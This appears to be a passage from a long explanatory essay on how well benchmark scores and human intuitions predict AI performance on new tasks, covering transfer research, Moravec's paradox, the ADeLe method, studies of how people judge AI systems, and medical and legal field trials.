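Zhu's predictions are impressive, and they support the inference from one kind of test to another more directly than the correlations do. But Zhu could make them only because other models had already taken the benchmark. Nobody knows the difficulty of an entirely new task. For a model with an ECI of 150 and a test with a slope of 0.1, the formula gives an expected score of 88% if the difficulty is 130 and 12% if it is 170. The model may well beat its rivals in both cases, but it would be useful only in the first.

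A model's performance on a single task is also harder to predict than its average over a benchmark. When *BenchScope* analysed the individual tasks within two programming benchmarks, the first component captured 50.5% of the variation in one and only 16.5% in the other. A model with a high average can still fail the particular task someone needs done.

The correlations also cannot reveal an ability that every model lacks. If no model can do something, all of them score zero, so there is no variation for a general factor to explain. The chess correlations likewise could not reveal abilities that all players share.

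A law firm choosing between two models released in the same month, with no other information, should expect the one with a much higher index to do better on a new test of legal drafting. It matters that the models were released at about the same time because, as Zhu points out, a ranking of models from different periods is largely a ranking by age. The firm should be more cautious if a developer has trained either model to do well on particular benchmarks, or if one is highly specialised, since Epoch AI warns that specialised models can have a low index and still be very capable in their own field. To find out whether the better model drafts contracts as well as the firm's lawyers do, the firm would have to give the model and the lawyers the same contracts to draft.

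## What makes two tasks similar for an AI?

The correlations between benchmarks show that a model that scores high on some tests usually scores high on others, but not whether getting better at one task makes a model better at another. Psychologists call this effect transfer, and they began testing for it more than a century ago by training people on one task and measuring whether they improved at a different one.

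Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested six people on one task, trained them on a related one, and then retested them on the first. Practice carried over only where the two tasks had "identical elements", and it sometimes made people worse at a similar task. In a later part of the series, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word that contained both an *e* and an *s*. If the theory of identical elements is right, this practice should help with another search only to the extent that the two searches share parts, rather than by training a general power of observation.

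The theory is hard to use for prediction because it doesn't specify the elements. Once we know that skill transfers between two tasks, we can usually find something they share.

Psychologists also distinguish near transfer, between similar tasks, from far transfer, between very different ones. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that researchers had made little progress on far transfer because they had not specified what "far" meant. The paper lists nine dimensions, three of which concern what is transferred. These are the kind of skill, how its effect on performance is measured, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six are the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, whether the person works alone or with others, and the modality, such as speech or writing. A student who learns statistics in a lecture and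 uses it ten years later to question a doctor has transferred it far on most of these dimensions. Because distance can vary along each dimension, Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to look for a single figure for how well far transfer works.

The relative importance of the same nine dimensions may be quite different for a language model. Its connection strengths don't fade over ten years, so elapsed time may make no difference to what it has learned. But replacing a written question with a picture may matter a lot, even if a person would hardly notice the change.

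### Moravec's paradox

The best-known claim about which tasks are hard for machines comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that we perceive and move so well that it feels effortless because natural selection has been improving these abilities in animals for hundreds of millions of years. He thought we do abstract reasoning badly and find it hard because it evolved recently.

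*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends a modified version of the paradox. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil suggests that we judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ at it. Walking seems easy because almost everyone can do it, and chess seems hard because the best players are far better than the average person. But people may all be good at walking because the ability evolved over such a long time, in which case a skill that varies little between people could be harder to build into a machine.

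On this basis, Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and much of software engineering before plumbing, car repair or surgery. Progress since then fits the forecast. But the forecast also took into account how much training data each field had, so its success only partly supports the evolutionary explanation.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and argues that it seems true because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. If 400 tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, human difficulty would not predict AI difficulty. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hopeless for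 both, such as predicting hit songs. If we drop those 200 tasks, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and the reverse, so the paradox appears to hold perfectly because of how we chose the tasks.

Narayanan also notes that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until a breakthrough around 2012 made object recognition much better. Robotics could improve just as suddenly, which is a good reason not to rely on the paradox for forecasts. But a handful of examples is still enough to refute the assumption that a machine must master what a child can do before it can do what a professor can do.

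Erdil explicitly rejects the idea that human and AI difficulty are unrelated, and Narayanan's two neglected groups include many tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. To predict how an AI will do on a new task, we need to know which features of the task make it easy or hard for an AI.

### Features that matter to a language model

One of these features is how common the task and its answer are in the training data. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) predicted that training on next-word prediction would make models do better when the correct answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A person decoding it letter by letter can follow the same procedure whether the message is sensible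 or odd.

The models that McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested in 2023 behaved as predicted. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they tested o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. It was much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The same pattern appeared when o1 decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words, and swapped certain words with the ones before them. The likelihood of the answer therefore helped predict o1's success on four tasks that look unrelated to us.

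Task frequency affected o1 less than it affected earlier models. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But when the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with *i*, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The easier version hadn't shown this difference because o1 got nearly everything right. o1 also used far more text in its hidden reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, so the two tasks weren't equally easy for it despite the nearly equal scores.

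These results are from 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive to probability. McCoy and colleagues suggested that models might avoid the problem by running code. In September 2026, Math Misery?'s blog post *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* gave chatbots a maze of 91 hexagonal cells, each containing a number. The solver had to pass through every cell except the centre exactly once and divide the route into sections that each added up to 20. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a C program and returned a valid solution. ChatGPT stopped without solving it, possibly because it ran out of time. This was one informal trial, but it shows how a tool can change which tasks are similar for an AI. People think of solving a maze and writing software as different skills, but Fable solved the maze by writing software.

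Another feature is how long the task takes a human expert, which METR and others use to track the progress of AI agents. Length matters partly because errors accumulate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise that contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are. If a model gets each addition right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole exercise right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The exercise is harder than a single addition but requires no more mathematical ability. A model that checks its work can do better than this calculation suggests.

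Two tasks that take an expert equally long can be very different for an AI. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them reasonably well. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours to read the text. In 2025, METR estimated that leading models could handle tasks of about an hour or more in several kinds of reasoning and coding, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen. Models have improved a great deal since, but a time horizon measured on software tasks shouldn't be applied to other work without evidence from that work.

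How quickly and reliably someone can check the result also matters. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from each result, but as Narayanan points out, nobody can give an AI immediate and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. Researchers disagree about how far skills learned with such feedback carry over to fields that lack it. Checking can also help while a model is working. In the maze, a program can add up the numbers in each section and reject any route that breaks the rules, but it can't test in the same way whether a client will find a letter reassuring.

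Tasks can also depend on context that nobody has written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. A lawyer who has worked for a client for years may know that the client hates long emails and will never sue a supplier, and may not think to mention either when delegating. Two requests to draft a letter can then look identical even though one depends on facts the model doesn't have. Mollick's request for a poetry course may also have left out something the model needed.

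Finally, the form of the input can matter even when the content is the same. GPT-5 did much better at the token-finding game described earlier when researchers added a written description to the picture. The prompt for the hexagonal maze also listed every number row by row, so Fable's success doesn't show that it could have solved the puzzle from the image alone.

### A model that can solve only hard puzzles

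These features are hard to separate in most language models because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on a single task, the 15 puzzle. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order.

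Bhatia turned the puzzle into a small language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to show that the puzzle is solved. Each sentence describes the board in 16 symbols and then lists the tiles to move, in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional algorithm, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences. Predicting the symbol after a board therefore meant choosing a move. The model had the same kind of design as the one behind ChatGPT, but its training data contained no human language.

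The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 random test boards (99.9%), and on 2,996 of them it played exactly the same moves as the algorithm. It could not have done this by memorising boards, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the training data included only a million of them.

Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made several moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It had little uncertainty about its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of more than 97%.

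The model's accuracy was nearly perfect on the difficult boards that made up most of its training data, but fell sharply on easier ones. Almost all random boards are well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. Boards that people find easy were therefore extremely unusual starting points for the model.

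Yet the training data included positions one move from the end a million times, since every solution passes through one. The model also played the last move correctly nearly every time it reached that point by itself. But in training, a nearly solved position always came after a scrambled board and a long list of moves, never as the opening 16 symbols. A person would say that these are the same puzzle because the tiles are in the same places, but for this model they were different tasks, and it had learned only the one in which the position follows a list of moves.

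We should be careful about applying this result to large models. Bhatia's model had no other knowledge, couldn't write a program or check its moves, and learned only by imitation. A leading model's training data may include an explanation of the 15 puzzle and thousands of similar games. The experiment still shows that a system can perform almost perfectly on a huge number of new cases without learning the rule that a person would infer from the same performance. A test with 3,000 random boards would never have revealed that the model hadn't learned the rule, because the test boards were as scrambled as the training boards.

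### Predicting success from a task's demands

We could compare two tasks by measuring what each requires, rather than judging their similarity by eye. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* a method for doing this called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels).

The researchers first wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. The researchers also recorded how hard each task's answer was to guess.

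GPT-4o then applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions, discussed their differences and settled on shared ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

The researchers then tested 15 language models on all the questions and worked out a level for each of a model's abilities. For natural science, for example, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science, plotted how often the model succeeded at each level, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For one of Meta's large Llama models, that level was 4.3.

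Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning (finding a rule from examples). It scored 90.5% on the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, where a typical question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those abilities. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, so someone who saw only one of the scores could have concluded that the model reasons very well or that it barely reasons at all.

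A benchmark's name can also hide what makes its questions hard. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but the ratings suggest it mainly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a patient's record. For an AI, it may be more similar to searching a long contract than to other medical exams.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each AI to estimate the probability that it would answer a given question correctly, based on the 18 demand ratings and the guessing measure. They compared these models with two methods that used the text of the questions directly. The table shows how often each method gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the AI got right than to one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.50.

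| What the prediction used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The average meaning of the questions' words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to judgements of similarity. Within the same tasks, questions that use similar words tend to have similar results, but predicting results from wording did slightly worse than chance on a new benchmark. The demand ratings also lost some accuracy there but remained useful.

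Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure seems to be the method's score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of its predictions were right. On entirely new benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o was 0.83. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this drop to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 often succeeded even at the highest level. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the method needs harder questions to be informative about them. It also covers only written tasks, so it is of little use for assessing robots or agents that work for days.

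It is unclear how much the results depend on the choice of scales. The 2025 version of the paper reported that six of them predicted success about as well as the full set, while the *Nature* version reports that no subset tested came close. In a later article promoting the method, the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers then build and test predictions from it. If so, good predictions are not evidence that a model has 18 separate abilities. The same article criticises METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index for reducing performance to one dimension. The results above give this criticism some support, although the table doesn't test either measure.

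The results also limit how far we can take Moravec's paradox. On most of the scales, which people can understand and apply, success rates were lower for questions with higher demands. So among written tasks, those that look more demanding to us are usually harder for a language model. This ordering is most likely to fail when we compare different kinds of task, or when a task that looks simple is unusual in a way people don't notice.

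### What failing an easy task tells us

Suppose 30% of a group can do a hard task. Of those who can, 1% fail an easy task, and of those who can't, 20% fail it. If we learn that someone failed the easy task, the chance that they can do the hard one drops from 30% to about 2%. This is why it seems natural to dismiss an expert who makes a childish mistake.

Suppose instead that AI systems able to do the hard task fail the easy one 30% of the time, and the rest fail it 50% of the time. Failing the easy task then lowers the chance that a system can do the hard one only from 30% to about 20%. All these numbers are invented, but the first pair of failure rates assumes that people learn easy things before hard ones, or need the easy skill for the hard task. Neither was true of Bhatia's model. Someone who tested it only on the one-move board would have concluded that it couldn't solve the puzzle at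 all, and would have been wrong about more than 99.9% of boards.

Current models show the same thing. Claude Fable 5.2 turned Mollick's keyboard into a games console but didn't notice that its poetry course was dull. Most people would notice a dull course, but very few could reprogram the keyboard. Similarly, UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains that standard training fails to teach language models to multiply large numbers, partly because the models have to keep intermediate results for later steps. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, though a sceptic might have inferred from its poor multiplication that it was a long way from doing so. Mathematicians don't need to multiply large numbers in their heads, and neither do models that can run code.

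Failing an easy task is much more informative when that task is part of the hard one. If a model often misreads the figures on invoices, we shouldn't trust it to produce a company's accounts from them, however well it understands accounting. Easy tasks can also matter for their own sake. If a games company used Bhatia's model to give hints, it would work well for players who had just started but give a wrong answer to players who asked for help with the last move.

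## How do people guess what an AI can do from what they have seen it do?

Most people try an AI system on a few tasks, see what it gets right, and use it for whatever else they think it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make these guesses the human generalization function. Given one question, whether the model answered it correctly, and a second question, the function returns how likely a person then thinks the model is to get the second question right.

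To measure the function, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks: the 57 subjects in MMLU and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark meant to be difficult for language models.

Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. This is often sensible, because one answer is weak evidence about an unrelated subject. To find more informative ones, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and chose most of the later pairs from its top predictions. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

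Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT identified the pair that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. This suggests that people generalize in fairly regular ways. BERT's predictions also indicate that wrong answers change more minds than right ones. For example, people probably won't revise their estimate for a difficult chemistry question after a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong.

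### When people choose the questions

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but users choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ_x h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question, f is the model and f(x) is its answer. The function t is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions that are x. This share would be the same for every model on a benchmark, but in use it depends on f, because people ask more of a model they trust more.

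The paper illustrates this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user realises that the first model can only do arithmetic and gives it only those 100 questions, so it scores 100%. After seeing the second model solve multivariable problems, the user assumes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, or 67%. The more capable model therefore performs worse by this formula.

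Whether the user is worse off depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Compared with the first model, the second gives 100 more correct answers but also 100 wrong ones. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one subtracts *c*, the first model is worth 100 to the user and the second is worth 200 − 100*c*. The second is better if *c* is below 1, but is worth nothing if *c* is 2.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight real models, using BERT to predict what people would believe about each one. They scored how well the predicted beliefs matched what each model got right and wrong, from 0 to 1, giving mistakes more weight to represent more cautious users. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It scored worst (0.379) for users who needed to be 99% sure, while the much weaker Alpaca scored best (0.392). The researchers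 concluded that larger models can make people overconfident, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference at 99% is small, and it doesn't mean that cautious users would have been safer with Alpaca. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong, and making fewer mistakes doesn't improve it. Suppose people trust 63% of a strong model's wrong answers and 61% of a weak model's. The strong model scores worse, but if it gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the weak model gets 600 wrong, people accept 63 of the strong model's wrong answers and 366 of the weak model's. The result does suggest that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than those of weaker models.

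Some of the mistakes would have been hard for anyone to foresee. A large Llama 2 model correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but couldn't tell which of two short stories described something clearly immoral. It also kept track of one football player through a series of position changes, then lost track of another in an almost identical puzzle.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with recent ones. The survey data may be less outdated than the model scores, because respondents were judging hypothetical models, but people have had more practice with AI since then. Even so, Morris, Altman and colleagues wrote in January 2026, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, that leading models still failed at some tasks that most people find simple.

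In a small additional experiment with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people were better at predicting other people's answers than a language model's. One possible reason is that participants used what they knew about people to predict both.

### Judging an AI by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this explanation, which they call human projection. In their model, a person judges how difficult a task *t* is for an AI as follows:

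δ̃_A(t) = λδ_H(t) + (1 − λ)δ_A(t)

δ_H is the task's difficulty for people, δ_A is its real difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. When λ is 1, the person relies entirely on human difficulty. The model also assumes that people treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy one as strong evidence against it.

One study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics assessment and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right in August 2023, but how hard a problem was for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it right. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found harder. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated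 it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Participants then learned whether ChatGPT had solved another problem, and revised their estimate of how likely it was to solve a hard one. Failing an easy problem lowered their estimates more than failing a hard one. The study's figures imply a difference of about 5 percentage points between a problem that 9% of people get wrong and one that 77% get wrong. Difficulty mattered more after a success. Solving a problem that 87% of people get wrong raised estimates by about 13 points more than solving one that 7% get wrong.

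Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw answers that were equally useless but further from the question, such as a recommendation for baby food. In the first group, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% in the second. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the stranger mistakes discouraged people from using a good chatbot.

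A failure can damage trust even when the task is hard for people. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI meant to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered it by only about 12 points more.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that people are less willing to use an AI tool after it fails at easy tasks than after it fails at hard ones. In the experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average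 bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones. They also lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, at least when the tool had made five errors. Anthis and colleagues suggest that participants easily noticed the pattern of errors, whichever diagrams the tool got wrong. This could explain why the results differed from those of the mathematics experiment, where participants saw only one result and had to rely more on what they already believed.

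### Does experience correct the guesses?

Dreyfuss and Raux also gave people much more experience with an AI. Participants assigned 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Half were grade-school problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved both kinds 66% of the time. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. They could expect 10.1 correct answers from people alone, 13.2 from the AI alone, and 14.4 from giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones.

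Many participants had still not found the best arrangement after 60 rounds. When the researchers presented the AI as a humanlike assistant called Morgan, 55% chose the best arrangement and 34% gave the AI everything. When they presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best arrangement and 15% gave the AI everything. Making the AI seem less human apparently helped people learn from its results. However, each group had fewer than 60 people, and in an earlier, larger sample, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave the AI everything but didn't increase the share who chose the best arrangement. The researchers think many of the participants in that sample hadn't realised which problems were harder for people.

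Experience can also fail to correct a belief because people stop collecting evidence. Someone who decides early on that an AI is useless will stop giving it problems and never find out otherwise. And someone who assumes that problems harder for people are always harder for AI will conclude, after seeing it beat people at hard problems, that it must beat them at easy ones too.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, removed the first of these obstacles by showing 240 people the AI's answer and the correct answer in every round, whether or not they had used the AI. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time in checking grammar, 60% in planning trips and 90% in answering questions about images. People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. For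 example, if a correct answer should have raised someone's estimate from 60% to 64%, it would typically have raised it to about 62%. The researchers calculated the correct adjustment partly from what participants had said they would believe after one right or wrong answer.

Estimates also carried over from one task to the next. When a person's final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, because a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict for real systems, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The three success rates were unrelated in this experiment, but participants could not have known that at the start.

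Expecting an AI to perform at the same level across tasks is a mistake once there is evidence against it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people still expected an AI's abilities to be closely related after seeing that they weren't.

Telling people where a model succeeds or fails can produce new mistakes if they can't tell which tasks the description covers. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), participants learned patterns in a model's performance, including that it tended to do well on sociology questions. They predicted failure on 16 questions about moral scenarios before the lesson, but on only 3 afterwards. The researchers suspect that participants mistook those questions for sociology.

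### When is a human-like guess good enough?

How difficult people find a task often gives at least some indication of how likely an AI is to fail at it. Dreyfuss and Raux see projection as more than a simple bias, because people may rely on it when they have little information about an AI. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models with about 10,000 human solvers for each of a set of *New York Times* word puzzles. The correlation between human difficulty and how often a model missed an answer ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. If both follow bell curves, then in about 59% to 64% of pairs of answers, the one that people find harder is also the one the model misses more often, which is only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

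As models get stronger, how hard a task is for humans can become a poor guide to whether a model can do it. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, grouped puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18% of the puzzles with no correct human judgements and 47% of those with three. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles with no correct human judgements, so someone who assumed that these were too hard for it would usually have been wrong.

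For some tasks, how hard people find the work is not a useful guide to how well an AI will do, even as a first guess. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines results on AI grading of short answers, found no reliable link between how closely human graders agreed with each other and how well language models did. Human graders may disagree because the marking rules are vague, while a model may struggle with a child's spelling. Predictions based on human difficulty should get less weight whenever a task has a feature that matters to a model but not to people, such as an unusual format.

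The initial guess also deserves less weight as results from the AI come in. Suppose someone expects an AI to solve 90% of grade-school problems and gives that guess as much weight as five observed results. The AI then solves 20 of 30 problems. The new estimate is (0.9 × 5 + 20) / 35, or 70%. That is already below the 78% that people solve, so people are the better choice for these problems.

This works only if the person keeps separate records for separate kinds of task. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, someone who pooled the results from the easy and hard problems would have found that the AI was right about 66% of the time and people about 50%, and would have given every problem to the AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about adoption: a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable.

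## How well have expert-level test scores predicted performance at work?

The best way to check whether a model's test scores predict its performance at work is to measure both. Few studies do this with the same model, and their results are often out of date when they appear, because a trial can take more than a year to run and publish, while developers release new models every few months.

### Medicine

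In a randomised study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants used 2024 language models to decide what was wrong and what to do. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone, given a complete description in a single prompt, identified the condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the models in conversation identified it 34% of the time, which was no better than people without a model.

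The drop was smaller for decisions about what to do, such as staying at home or going to hospital. The models alone were right 56% of the time, and people using them were right 44% of the time. But 56% is hardly an expert-level score, so someone who knew only the 95% figure would have overestimated the models' advice even when they worked alone.

Raman and colleagues divided the 61-point gap in diagnosis by changing one condition at a time. When patients instead of doctors wrote the question, accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. When a conversation replaced the single question, it fell to 64%. They attribute the last 30 points to the step from the model's answer to the person's decision. This division is rough because the last figure is whatever the first two changes left unexplained. It suggests that a benchmark with patients' own questions and real conversations could have revealed about half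 of the gap, and that only a study of people making decisions could have revealed the rest.

A doctor who writes a test question about meningitis knows to mention a stiff neck, but a patient asking a model for help may leave it out, or may not recognise the right answer when the model suggests several. Trained health workers should be better at both, but giving them a model has not clearly helped their patients either.

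*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often provide primary care where doctors are scarce. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool by OpenAI, Nairobi County and the clinics' operator, describes it as a safety net that identifies possible mistakes in notes and decisions.

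The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After allowing for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Because treatment rarely failed, even a perfect adviser could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

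The officers also ignored much of the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious warning, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in only 28.4% of cases.

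Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a similar difference between paperwork and care at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a model's feedback. The AEA RCT Registry lists the model as OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and dates the work to January–May 2025. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infections without detecting significantly more disease.

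Language models are very good at writing plans that read well, so a reviewer who sees only the plan may overestimate how much the patient's care has improved. The same could happen wherever people judge AI work from documents.

### Law

Language models have been passing the bar exam since 2023. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test much closer to legal practice. In each task, the AI receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce work for review, as a junior lawyer at a large firm might.

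Artificial Analysis (2026) tested 28 models on these tasks in July 2026. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen models fully completed none of the tasks. All the leading models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4 was when it passed the bar exam, so passing the exam appears to be weak evidence that a model can finish this kind of work.

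Both of Fable's figures can be true because each task has so many requirements. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a student project at Stanford, counts 74,990 requirements in 1,251 tasks, or about 60 per task. If a model met each requirement 93.6% of the time and its misses were independent, it would complete only about 2% of the tasks (0.936^60). Fable completed more than that, presumably because its misses were concentrated in certain tasks. A model with independent misses would have to meet about 98.9% of the requirements to complete half of the tasks.

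Neither figure measures what happens to clients, and which one matters more depends on who checks the work. A draft that misses four of 60 points is useful to a senior lawyer who can quickly spot and fix the gaps. If finding them means rereading all the documents, the draft may save little time.

AI models now invent important facts or sources much less often. The current version of the test counts any task containing such a "material hallucination" as failed. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced about three per 100 tasks in one of its settings.

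### Software

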